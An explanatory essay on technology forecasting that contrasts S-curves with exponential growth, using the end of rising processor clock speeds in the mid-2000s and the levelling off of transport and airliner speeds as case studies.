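# Mistaking the middle of an S-curve for an exponential in technology forecasting

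## Exponential and logistic growth, and when they come apart

Technology forecasters try to estimate how far and how fast some measure of a technology will change, such as how many people will own a device or how much computing a dollar will buy. Many such measures grow exponentially for years, by about the same percentage in every period, and then level off. An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises faster and faster, then more and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. Its early part is so close to an exponential that a forecaster who has seen only that part can mistake one for the other, and a forecast that extends the wrong curve for another twenty years can be off by a factor of a hundred.

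*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on forecasting the energy transition, traces S-curves to Benjamin Gompertz's 1825 work on human mortality and Pierre-François Verhulst's 1838 work on population. Economists and engineers later fitted them to data on hybrid corn, coal, railways and telephones. Wagenvoort collected 120 growth histories, from twelfth-century monasteries to mobile phones.

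### The two equations

Write y for the level of a quantity and y′ for its absolute increase per unit of time. Exponential growth follows the equation

y′ = ky

where k is the growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time. Since k never changes, the doubling time never changes either (it is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k), and on a logarithmic scale the quantity traces a straight line. Nothing in the equation brings the growth to an end.

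Verhulst's curve, the logistic, has one more term:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The fraction of the ceiling already reached is f = y/L, so the bracket, 1 − y/L, is the fraction still to go. The constant k is now the growth rate at the start, when y is tiny compared with L and the bracket is almost 1.

*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses an epidemic to show why logistic growth slows. In its example, everyone in a population has the same number of friends, picked at random. While the disease is rare, an infected person can pass it to nearly every friend they meet. Once half the population has caught it, only half of those friends are still uninfected, so the growth rate has halved.

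That result holds at every level. Dividing the logistic equation by y gives the growth rate at any moment:

y′/y = k(1 − f)

In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity approaches its ceiling. The rate is still 90% of its original value when the quantity reaches 10% of the ceiling, and it drops to half its original value when the quantity reaches 50%.

How far has the curve fallen below the exponential by then? Take the ratio of what the quantity has covered to what remains, f/(1 − f). The top of this ratio grows at the rate k(1 − f), the bottom shrinks at the rate kf, and the two add up to k. So the ratio grows exponentially for ever, even while y itself slows down. Multiply it by L and the result is the exponential that the logistic curve follows at the start, when 1 − f is as good as 1. Call that exponential E. Then E = Lf/(1 − f), and because y = Lf,

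y = (1 − f)E

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, it lies below its matching exponential by the same fraction. In natural logarithms the gap is −ln(1 − f), which is 0.105 at 10% of the ceiling and 0.69 at half. On a logarithmic chart that covers three powers of ten, the gap at 10% takes up about 1.5% of the chart's height, which few people would notice.

### Why "the middle" is a loose phrase

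A logistic curve is easiest to mistake for an exponential before its middle, although the usual warning is about mistaking the middle itself. The middle is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and the absolute increase per period is largest. By then the proportional growth rate has fallen to half its early value, and the curve is half as high as the exponential it first resembled. Around this point the level rises almost in a straight line. Anyone who plots the data on a logarithmic scale, with enough of the earlier record to compare, should see the bend.

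An S-curve most closely resembles an exponential well before its midpoint. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tabulated how the two diverge to argue that every natural exponential turns out to be an S-curve. In his table, the exponential exceeds the S-curve by 11.1% when the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, by 15% at 13%, and by 100% at 50%. Modis describes these gaps as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the S-curve's own level, equal to f/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the ceiling reached. Modis, a physicist who works as a forecasting consultant, judges that a 15% gap is enough to tell the two curves apart. The ceiling is then still about seven times higher than the current level.

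That threshold assumes forecasters know the matching exponential. In practice they have to fit one to the data, and the fit can partly compensate for the slowing with a slightly lower growth rate. In Modis's own example, an exponential fitted to cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 does about as well as a logistic curve, and the two diverge only at around 20% of his estimated ceiling.

A worked example gives a sense of the timing. Suppose a quantity starts at one thousandth of its ceiling and doubles every two years.

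| Years elapsed | Logistic curve, share of ceiling | Matching exponential, share of ceiling | Doubling time at the current growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 years |
| 13.6 | 10% | 11% | 2.2 years |
| 16.8 | 25% | 33% | 2.7 years |
| 19.9 | 50% | 100% | 4 years |
| 23.1 | 75% | 300% | 8 years |
| 26.3 | 90% | 900% | 20 years |

The trend looks like steady doubling for more than thirteen years. Just over six years later, it reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, while the exponential has reached the full ceiling. The curve is nearly straight between 25% and 75% of the ceiling, where the quantity gains 6.5% to 8.7% of the ceiling each year.

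Between 10% and 50% of the ceiling, the ratio f/(1 − f) rises ninefold, from one ninth to one. This takes about 3.2 of the early doubling times, regardless of the starting level. For a quantity that initially doubles every six months, that is 19 months. The curve therefore goes from barely distinguishable from an exponential to growing at half its early rate in about three early doubling times, so a long record of steady growth gives very little warning.

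### Adoption and performance

All of this depends on whether the bracketed term in the logistic equation is justified. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) says that natural growth requires something able to multiply and a finite niche for it to fill.

The spread of a product through a population has both. Owners prompt other people to buy, and the stock of people who have not yet bought runs down. The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned this into a formula, which Wagenvoort sets out. If M people might ever buy and N have bought so far, the number of new buyers per period is

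(p + qN/M)(M − N)

where p is the pull of outside influences such as advertising and q is the strength of imitation. Set p to zero and the formula becomes qN(1 − N/M), the logistic equation with q in place of k and M in place of L. Real adoption curves are often lopsided, and other S-shaped formulas allow for that, but the reason for the slowing is the same.

A forecaster can often put an upper bound on the ceiling on adoption by counting potential adopters, since no more than 100% of households can own a refrigerator. But the ceiling can move while a product is still spreading. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) describes "stock adjustment" models, in which the number of potential adopters rises as the product improves and appeals to more people.

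Performance, such as the energy that a kilogram of battery can hold, does not spread from person to person as adoption does, and its scale has no 100% mark. Physics may well set a limit, but there is no shrinking pool of remaining customers, and so no general reason for the growth rate to fall as performance rises. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that researchers have sometimes drawn S-curves for the performance of single components or product generations. Over the long run, however, it treats each field of technology as improving exponentially, at a roughly constant rate that differs from field to field. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives a range of 3.1% to 65% a year, which means doubling times from about 23 years down to less than a year and a half.

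Those historical rates show that a field can improve steadily for a long time, but not how the improvement ends. It may end abruptly, with growth at full speed until a physical limit or a budget stops it. One commenter under the LessWrong post *all exponentials are eventually s curves* thought research progress in particular tends to look like exponentials that run into brick walls. The commenter offered no data, but such a pattern is mathematically possible. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* plots a curve whose braking term stays at exactly zero until the level reaches half the ceiling, and only then begins to rise. Up to that point the curve is a pure exponential, whereas a logistic curve would already have lost half its growth rate. A forecaster watching for a gradual bend would have had no warning.

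### Two ways to be wrong

A forecaster looking at a rising curve can err by extending growth that is about to slow or by predicting a slowdown that does not come.

In the worked example, suppose the forecaster first looks at the quantity in year 13.6, when it is at 10% of its ceiling, and projects ten more years of doubling every two years. She forecasts 3.2 times the ceiling, but the quantity reaches 78% of it, so her forecast is about four times too high. If she projects twenty years ahead, her forecast is about a hundred times too high.

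Now suppose she meets it in year 6.7, at 1% of its ceiling. She reasons that nothing grows for ever and draws a logistic curve with the present at its midpoint. Her predicted ceiling is twice the current level, which is fifty times too low, and the quantity passes it two years later. Another commenter on the LessWrong post called placing the present at the halfway point the natural failure mode of people who draw S-curves. Official solar forecasts have made this mistake too. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, shows a series of official outlooks that repeatedly predicted solar installations would soon level off, while actual installations kept growing.

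The LessWrong commenters were roughly arguing about which mistake is worse. The post's author held that growth always ends, so a model that leaves out the end is incomplete. His critics agreed that growth always ends but didn't think knowing this helped. Drawing an S-curve requires a value for L, which often can't be determined from the early data. One critic compared using an exponential to assuming constant gravity when calculating a baseball's path, since gravity weakens with height but not enough to matter in a ballpark.

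The critics are right that knowing a ceiling exists isn't enough to locate it. But the commenter who made the baseball comparison also pointed out its weakness: a baseball comes back down into the region where the approximation works, while exponential growth takes a quantity out of that region, and sooner than intuition suggests. If the ceiling in the worked example were ten times higher, the inflection point would come in about year 26.6 instead of year 19.9. An error that large would ruin a forecast of the final level but change the date of the slowdown by less than seven years.

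## Choosing the quantity to forecast: processor clock speeds

The forecaster in the previous section had a single curve to extend, but a real technology has many, and a forecast can fail because it follows the wrong one. In 2000, at least four measures of processors were rising: the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches), the clock speed, the speed at which a processor ran a single program, and the total work it could do per second. The four had risen together for so long that people used Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors, as a name for all of them. A few years later, clock speeds almost stopped rising, while the number of transistors kept doubling.

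### Thirty years of faster clocks

A processor works in step with a clock signal, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. The first single-chip microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of November 1971, had 2,300 transistors and ran at up to 740,000 ticks per second, according to *CPU DB*, a paper by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues about an open database of processors. In January 2002, Intel introduced a Pentium 4 that ran at 2.2 gigahertz (GHz), or 2.2 billion ticks per second (Intel, 2002). That is a 3,000-fold rise in thirty years, or about 30% a year.

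The growth was fastest at the end. Intel's 386 ran at 16 MHz in 1985, and its first Pentium ran at up to 66 MHz in 1993. Clock speed rose by about 21% a year between those two chips, then by about 49% a year from 1993 to January 2002. Intel (2000) demonstrated its first 1 GHz production systems in February 2000, and eighteen months later Intel (2001) launched a 2 GHz chip.

### What the industry forecast, and what happened

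In December 2000 Intel announced a transistor that would let it build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (Bekker, 2000, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*). The following June, Intel (2001) promised chips with a billion transistors, running at close to 20 GHz on less than one volt, in about 2007. Journalists reached similar numbers on their own. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* projected 8 to 10 GHz within five years, on the assumption that the Pentium 4 design could achieve a gain similar to the ninefold increase in clock speed over the life of Intel's previous design.

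The most detailed forecasts came from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States compiled with more than 800 contributors. The table compares the clock speeds forecast in the 2001 and 2003 editions with the speed of the fastest desktop processor Intel had sold by the end of each year. NIST, the US standards institute, reproduced the 2003 figures.

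| Year | 2001 forecast (GHz) | 2003 forecast (GHz) | Intel's fastest desktop chip to date (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | – | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.3 | – | 3.1 |
| 2003 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2006 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 3.8 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | – | 53.2 | 5.0 |

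The outcomes from 2013 on are boost speeds, which a chip reaches for short periods, so they make the later years look better than they were. Some server chips ran faster (IBM sold one at 4.7 GHz in 2007), but not by enough to make the forecasts accurate.

The forecasts were too low for three years, but by 2016 the 2001 forecast was more than six times too high. The 2003 forecast was nine times too high, even though it was based on two more years of data.

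Intel's promise for 2007 included several figures, and the company came much closer to some than to others. It had tied the promise to 45-nanometre transistors, and in January 2007 Intel (2007) reported working processors of that generation, on schedule. According to an undated Intel brochure, the company had already demonstrated a processor with 1.7 billion transistors. But the first 45-nanometre desktop chips ran at about 3 GHz, less than a sixth of the promised speed.

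Readers can easily mistake clock speed forecasts for data. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a popular chart from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, joins measured speeds for 1976 to 1999 to ITRS forecasts for 2001 to 2016. The forecasts cover more than a third of the chart's period, and they were wrong.

### Where the speed came from

According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), processor clock speeds had historically doubled with each generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller transistors, which switch faster, contributed a factor of about 1.4, and the way engineers divided up the work contributed another 1.4.

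A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. The clock cannot tick faster than the slowest stage can finish, so engineers raise clock speed by dividing the work into more, shorter stages. They measure stage length in standard gate delays, each being the time a simple circuit takes to drive four copies of itself. A tick lasted about 32 gate delays in one generation and 26 in the next. ITRS put the practical minimum at 14 to 16, because some basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers, take about that long.

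This source of growth therefore had a calculable limit. Cutting the tick from 26 delays to 16 raises the clock speed by a factor of 1.6, which is less than one and a half more steps of 1.4. The 2001 forecast allowed for this by holding the tick at 16 delays from about 2004. Later editions held it at 12, which alone raises the clock speed by a third and probably explains most of the difference between the two forecasts for 2007.

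ITRS had therefore forecast a slowdown. It expected the other source of speed gains, the faster switching of smaller transistors, to continue, but whether it could continue depended on heat.

### Why heat stopped the clock

When a transistor switches, it charges a small electrical capacitance C up to the supply voltage V. At a clock speed f, the power this takes is proportional to

C × V² × f

and all of it turns into heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage in the same proportion. If both fall to 0.7 of their old value, the capacitance also falls to 0.7 and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. The power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Since the transistor's area has also halved, each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before. Under these rules, known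 as Dennard scaling, engineers could double the number of transistors and speed them all up without making the chip any hotter.

The industry did not quite follow the rules. In practice, ITRS noted, the voltage had fallen to only 0.85 per generation while the clock had doubled. Putting those numbers into the formula shows what that cost:

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Historical practice | Voltage no longer falling |
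|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 0.85 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |

The table overstates the heat of real chips because it assumes that transistors switch as often as before, when much of a chip's area is memory that is mostly idle. But it gets the direction of the change right. Engineers were accepting more heat to raise clock speeds long before the voltage stopped falling.

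Leakage stopped engineers from continuing to lower the supply voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too. But some current still flows when the gate voltage is below the threshold. At room temperature, the gate voltage must fall by at least 60 millivolts to cut this current by a factor of ten. That minimum depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts therefore multiplies the leakage of a switched-off transistor by up to ten.

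Kahng (2002), chair of the roadmap's design group, presented the plans for fast processors in the slides *ITRS-2001 Overview*. The threshold voltage was to fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007, while leakage rose a hundredfold. By 2016 the threshold was to be 0.003 volts, so low that a transistor would hardly ever be off, and leakage was to be a thousand times its 2001 level.

Current also leaked through the gate's insulating layer, which was only three atomic layers thick in Intel's test transistors. Engineers solved that problem with a new insulating material, which Intel (2003) announced and then used in its 2007 chips. But no new insulator could change the leakage below the threshold voltage, and supply voltages settled at around one volt. The 2001 roadmap had forecast 0.7 volts by 2007 and 0.4 by 2016.

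From then on, faster clocks made chips hotter. Raising the voltage to reach a higher speed added even more heat, because power grows with the square of the voltage (Naffziger, 2006). If a 20% faster clock needs 20% more voltage, power rises by 73%.

### Intel changes course

In February 2004 Intel (2004) launched a new Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, on its 90-nanometre process. It ran hot, and in May Intel cancelled the planned successor, Tejas. In August Intel (2004) announced that it had built memory chips with more than half a billion transistors on the next process, and that it was still introducing a new process every two years, in accordance with Moore's law. In October it cancelled a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4, and the line ended at 3.8 GHz. By that autumn the trend of rising clock speeds had ended at Intel, although the same factories were still keeping up with Moore's law.

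Intel used the extra transistors to put two processors, or cores, on one chip, and sold its first dual-core desktop processors in 2005, at up to 3.2 GHz. Two cores made sense because, under the power formula, running both at 80% of the clock speed and voltage takes about 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed (2 × 0.8³) and can do 1.6 times the work. Programmers get this gain only if they can split the work in two.

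The four trends have since gone separate ways.

- **Clock speed:** Intel's fastest desktop chip went from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to a boost speed of 6.2 GHz in 2024, or about 2.5% a year.
- **Speed on a single program:** John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook *Computer Architecture*, put its growth at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% for the few years after that. It bent at about the same time as the clock but more gently, because engineers kept finding ways to do more work per tick.
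- **Transistors per processor:** The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025, which joins two pieces of silicon and includes a graphics processor, has 184 billion. That is about 41% a year, against 40% a year from 1971 to 2000.
- **Total throughput:** In 2024 AMD sold a server processor with 192 cores and a base speed of 2.25 GHz. Multiplying cores by clock speed gives 114 times the figure for Intel's fastest single-core chip of 2004, a rise of about 27% a year before counting the extra work per tick. The AMD chip also draws about four times as much power.

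Chips for AI, which a later section covers, have pushed throughput further still.

### A kink, not a logistic curve

If clock speed had followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 4 GHz, it would have reached its inflection point at 2 GHz, in August 2001, and its percentage growth rate would already have halved. But clock speed had just doubled in about eighteen months, faster than its average in any earlier period. It still grew rapidly in 2002, when Intel's fastest chip went from 2.2 to 3.1 GHz. Growth then slowed sharply, and after November 2004 it stopped for years.

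That resembles the previous section's curve with delayed braking. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to clock speeds from 1971 to 2001 would have found no bend. Growth then fell to a much lower rate within about three years, but clock speeds did not settle at a fixed ceiling.

### What an engineer could have known

The relevant physics was already known. Sebastian Nickel reviewed the older literature in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a series of comments on LessWrong, and found that Dennard's 1974 paper warned that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". In a 1995 paper, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained the conflict between leakage and voltage at length and concluded that it would stay manageable until 2004.

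The 2001 roadmap gave a reason to doubt its own clock-speed table. In the chapter on processors, ITRS calculated that chips built by continuing existing methods would exceed the power limits of their packaging more than twentyfold by 2016. In June 2001 Intel said it saw no fundamental barriers to another decade of Moore's law, but that November its head of components research, Gerald Marcyk, spoke of "fundamental problems" with power, heat and leakage, as Scoop's *Breakthrough In Chip Transistor Design* (2001) reported. He still aimed for chips ten times as fast with no increase in power.

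A forecaster can know about a problem without knowing whether anyone will solve it. Engineers had got past many supposed limits, and the gate insulator shows that they still could. When Nickel asked Dennard whether the forecasts had been wishful thinking, Dennard declined to judge but said, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

The ITRS numbers were also partly targets. Equipment makers used them to plan what chip makers would need, and Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's built-in tensions. This excuses ITRS more than it excuses the people who read the tables as predictions. Even so, ITRS was slow to revise the targets. By Nickel's account, it did not add the limit on power to its reasons for expecting a slower clock until 2007. It then cut the expected growth from about 17% to 8% a year, starting from 4.7 GHz. At that rate, clock speeds would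 still have reached 9.4 GHz by 2016, about twice what Intel's desktop chips reached.

A neglected scenario in Kahng's slides, labeled "without innovation", did better. It counted only the gains from smaller transistors. It started at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, which gives 3.4 GHz for 2011 and 4.8 GHz for 2014. Intel's best desktop chips reached 3.9 and 4.4 GHz in those years. The scenario's accuracy was partly luck, since it put the clock at only 1 GHz in 2002, less than half the real figure. But leaving out the gains from shorter pipeline stages was right, because those gains were about to run out.

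By about 2001, a well-read engineer could have known that half of the growth in clock speeds would soon end, and that the other half depended on further voltage reductions, which physics made doubtful. The engineer could not have known the year growth would stop, or ruled out a new kind of transistor that would prolong it.

### Forecasting the parts

The first step is to write down the quantity that the decision depends on. Suppose a software firm in early 2002 has a program that runs as one long sequence of instructions, and wants to know how fast customers' machines will run it in five years. The firm needs to forecast clock speed multiplied by the work done per tick, because the number of transistors is a poor guide to how fast such a program will run. A company that serves web pages to thousands of separate visitors needs to forecast total throughput instead, and can count extra cores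 as a gain.

The next step is to list the components of that quantity and extrapolate each one separately. For the software firm, the clock's part of the calculation looks like this:

1. **Transistor speed.** It had been improving by about 17% a year, which gives a factor of 2.2 over five years.
2. **Gate delays per tick.** They could fall from 26 to 16 at best, a factor of 1.6 that the firm can count only once.
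3. **Heat.** It doesn't multiply the other two but caps them, and where the cap lies depends on the voltage.

Applied to a starting speed of 2.2 GHz, the first two components give 7.7 GHz by 2007. That is lower than the roughly 16 GHz given by extending the 1990s growth rate, but still twice the actual speed. Only adding the third component brings the forecast down to the actual speed. If the voltage keeps falling on schedule, about 7 GHz is possible. If the voltage stops falling, growth ends once chips reach the limit of affordable cooling. The firm can't tell in 2002 which will happen, but it can avoid a plan that works only at 7 GHz, and it knows to watch the voltage.

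Supply voltage was already higher than planned. The 2001 roadmap had fast processors running at 1.0 volt in 2002, but the Pentium 4 that Intel introduced that January needed about 1.5. Its clock speed was close to the roadmap's figure for 2002, and by November Intel was well ahead of that figure. Anyone who tracked only clock speed would have concluded that progress was ahead of schedule, but the extra speed came from keeping the voltage higher than the roadmap had projected.

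## Asking whether a successor technology will arrive: transport speed

In 2002 a forecaster of clock speeds could see that existing transistors could not get much faster, but could not tell whether a new kind would replace them. In transport, faster successors had kept arriving for more than a century, as trains outpaced horses, aircraft outpaced trains, and rockets outpaced aircraft. Some forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s treated this succession as a trend in its own right and extrapolated it.

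### Envelope curves

An envelope curve is a smooth curve drawn over the S-curves of successive technologies that serve the same purpose, touching each in turn. Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977), a report for NATO, explains how to draw one from plots of each technology's performance against time. In many published examples the envelope is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it grows exponentially even though every technology under it levels off.

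The envelope of successive S-curves keeps growing at the same rate only if new technologies arrive as often as before. Suppose each new technology multiplies speed by five before it levels off. If one arrives every 20 years, the envelope grows by 8.4% a year. If one arrives every 40 years, growth drops to 4.1%. If no successor arrives, the envelope flattens along with the last S-curve.

The physicist and economist Robert Ayres was a leading advocate of envelope curves in the 1960s. Ayres (2006) later explained in *Turning Point* that the reasoning was based on inertia: the economy changes course slowly, so past trends are more likely to continue than not. This gives forecasters a reason to expect a successor technology even if they don't know what it will be.

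In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) proposed that a breakthrough opens a new area of research, which yields large gains at first and then smaller ones, until engineers reach the next barrier. He thought that technically sophisticated people could foresee many breakthroughs. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. But Ayres judged the exact timing of breakthroughs very hard to predict, and an envelope forecast depends on that timing.

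Hetman had doubts about the method. He expected envelopes to become logistic curves themselves in the long run, and he noticed that the method's advocates had been citing the same examples for a decade.

### The speed records

The table gives speeds that people have reached in each kind of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Speed in miles per hour (year) |
|---|---|
| Steam trains | 30 (1829), 126 (1938) |
| Electric trains | 130 (1903), 357 (2007) |
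| Magnetic levitation trains | 375 (2015) |
| Propeller aircraft with piston engines | 30 (1903), 469 (1939), 528 (1989) |
| Jet aircraft | 606 (1945), 1,132 (1956), 2,070 (1965), 2,193 (1976) |
| Rocket aircraft | 700 (1947), 1,291 (1953), 2,094 (1956), 4,520 (1967) |
| Spacecraft | about 17,500 (1961), 24,791 (1969) |

The speed of propeller aircraft levelled off first. As they approached 500 mph, the tips of their blades neared the speed of sound, where drag rises steeply and thrust falls. Their speed record rose by only 13% in the fifty years after 1939. Their successor, the jet, first flew in August 1939, four months after a German pilot set that year's propeller record.

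Between the first supersonic flight in October 1947 and the return of Apollo 10 from the Moon in May 1969, the human speed record rose 35-fold, or 18% a year. No crew has gone appreciably faster since. If that growth rate had continued, people would now be travelling at about half the speed of light.

### The Air Force curve

In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine told a well-known story about an envelope curve said to have forecast the space age. According to Stine, in 1953 members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the history of speed to persuade the Air Force that space flight was coming. They predicted from the curve that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957.

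The evidence for the story is thin. Stine was writing more than three years after Sputnik, though he worked closely with a good informant, Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the office. Davis published his own speed chart in the Air University Quarterly Review (1960), but his discussion of it mentions no forecast from 1953. He also wrote that most of the best technical minds in the United States had failed to foresee how fast space technology would develop. Neither man reproduced a chart dated before Sputnik. The Air Force may well have drawn one, but the claim that it gave the right year rests on Stine's word.

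The date also depends on the curve and the data points chosen, and different points can move it by decades. In late 1953 the crewed record stood at 1,291 mph and had been growing by about 10.6% a year since 1947. At that rate, it would reach orbital speed around 1980. Stine said that science-fiction writers who used a plain exponential had expected space flight in about 1975. A forecast of 1957 requires either a curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale or data from uncrewed rockets, one of which had already reached about 5,150 mph in 1949.

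Spending decisions explain the date of the first satellite better than the speed curve does. In March 1948 a group of civilian scientists advising the US military found a satellite technically feasible, but recommended waiting because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had a use for it that justified the cost. The US government approved a scientific satellite in 1955, for an international research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union made similar plans. News reports in 1955 were therefore a better guide to the date than the curve.

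Davis thought the rate of technical progress was independent of funding and even of effort, and that extra effort mainly shortened the time between discovery and production. If he was right, a forecaster could extend the envelope without asking who would pay for the next vehicle.

Stine extended the trend in speed, which curved upwards even on logarithmic paper because each doubling took less time than the one before. Growth of that kind can reach infinity by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Stine's curve became vertical in 1982, when crewed vehicles were to reach "near-infinite speeds". From similar curves, he predicted that one person would control the energy output of the Sun by 1981, and that people born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents. Physicists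 had known since 1905 that nothing can travel faster than light, so the speed forecast was impossible when he made it.

Forecasters who did include a ceiling could also go badly wrong. Hetman reproduced a chart that fits a logistic curve to the speed of US combat aircraft, with the ceiling at orbital velocity:

y = 17,400 / (1 + 140e^(−0.652x))

Here y is the speed in miles per hour and x is the number of decades since 1920. The formula gives 1,540 mph for 1960, close to the jet record at the time. It gives 4,600 mph for 1980 and about 9,900 mph for 2000. The F-35 fighter, which entered service in 2015, has a top speed of about 1,200 mph. The formula's ceiling was physically sensible, but air forces stopped paying for aircraft that would come closer to it, because guided missiles could catch even faster aircraft and ballistic missiles could deliver a bomb sooner than any bomber.

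### Airliners

Passenger speed follows a different curve from record speed because airlines have to sell tickets, while a record takes only one flight, whatever the expense. The first scheduled airline flight, in 1914, covered 21 miles in Florida at almost a mile a minute. It was an hour and a half faster than the steamer and eleven and a half hours faster than the train, according to Tipton's *Scheduled Passenger Flight*. NASA compared the JN-4H, a biplane that carried early US air mail, with the Boeing 747B of about 1970. Cruising speed rose from about 75 to 580 mph, or roughly 4% a year for half a century.

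In the 1960s, planners expected supersonic airliners to come next. *Going Nowhere Fast*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that air travellers had always moved to faster aircraft when they could. FlightGlobal reports that forecasters at a 1967 airline industry conference predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with its French partner, estimated its own share as "at least 250".

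Governments had their own reasons to fund supersonic airliners. In November 1962 Najeeb Halaby, the head of the US aviation agency, warned President Kennedy that a successful Concorde would eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs. According to Horwitch, Halaby's decisive argument was that a president might one day fly in a foreign aircraft. The US government agreed to cover most of the development cost of an American rival. TIME's *Two for the SST Race* gave its planned speed as 1,800 mph. Boeing won the contract with the 2707, a design for about 250 passengers, but Congress ended the funding in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

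Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Air France and British Airways flew them from 1976 to 2003, at about 1,350 mph. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months.

The economist John Kay writes that the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, projected the pace of past change in transport and several other fields in its 1967 forecasts, and so anticipated far more than happened. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, made a much more accurate forecast around 1980. Because fuel costs were rising, it expected subsonic aircraft to dominate long-range travel for at least the rest of the century. Its report *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* put the cruising speed of the next long-range jets at up to 600 mph, or Mach 0.85 (85% of the speed of sound). The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at Mach 0.85.

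### Why passengers stopped going faster

In level flight, an aircraft's lift equals its weight, so its drag equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. That ratio is about 17 for a 747 but was about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2, because supersonic flight creates shock waves that carry energy away. Concorde therefore had nearly two and a half times as much drag per tonne as a 747. Its engines were very efficient at that speed, but it still burned roughly three times as much fuel per seat.

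**Heat.** Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop gets hot. If T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the stopped air reaches

T × (1 + 0.2M²)

At cruising height, where T is about 217, this gives −25 °C at Mach 0.85, 117 °C at Mach 2 and 334 °C at Mach 3. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken above about 130 °C. Concorde's designers could use aluminium by staying near Mach 2, while Boeing needed titanium for the 2707.

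A supersonic aircraft trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. For six months in 1964, the US government flew fighters over Oklahoma City to test how residents would react. The booms broke windows and drew thousands of complaints, according to Gizmodo. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left supersonic airliners mainly with ocean routes.

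Travel time is distance divided by speed, so each equal increase in speed saves less time than the last. The table leaves out time spent on the ground and climbing.

| Rise in cruising speed | Saved over 1,000 miles | Saved over 3,450 miles (London to New York) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 to 300 mph | 10 h | 34 h 30 min |
| 300 to 580 mph | 1 h 37 min | 5 h 33 min |
| 580 to 1,350 mph | 59 min | 3 h 24 min |
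| 1,350 to 2,700 mph | 22 min | 1 h 17 min |

On a 1,000-mile trip, a Concorde would have saved less time than the 21-mile flight of 1914 saved against the steamer.

Engineers tried again in the 1990s, when NASA funded a $1.3 billion study of an airliner that would have carried 290 passengers at Mach 2.4 and cut the flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo from 10.3 hours to 4.5. AirlineRatings reports that the partners dropped the project because they could not carry three times Concorde's load twice as far without raising standard fares or harming the environment.

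### Physical and economic limits

No amount of spending can overcome a physical limit. At an economic limit, engineers could build something faster, but nobody will pay for it. Concorde exceeded the limit on passenger speed for 27 years, so that limit is economic. The distinction matters to forecasters because an economic limit moves when costs, laws or customers change.

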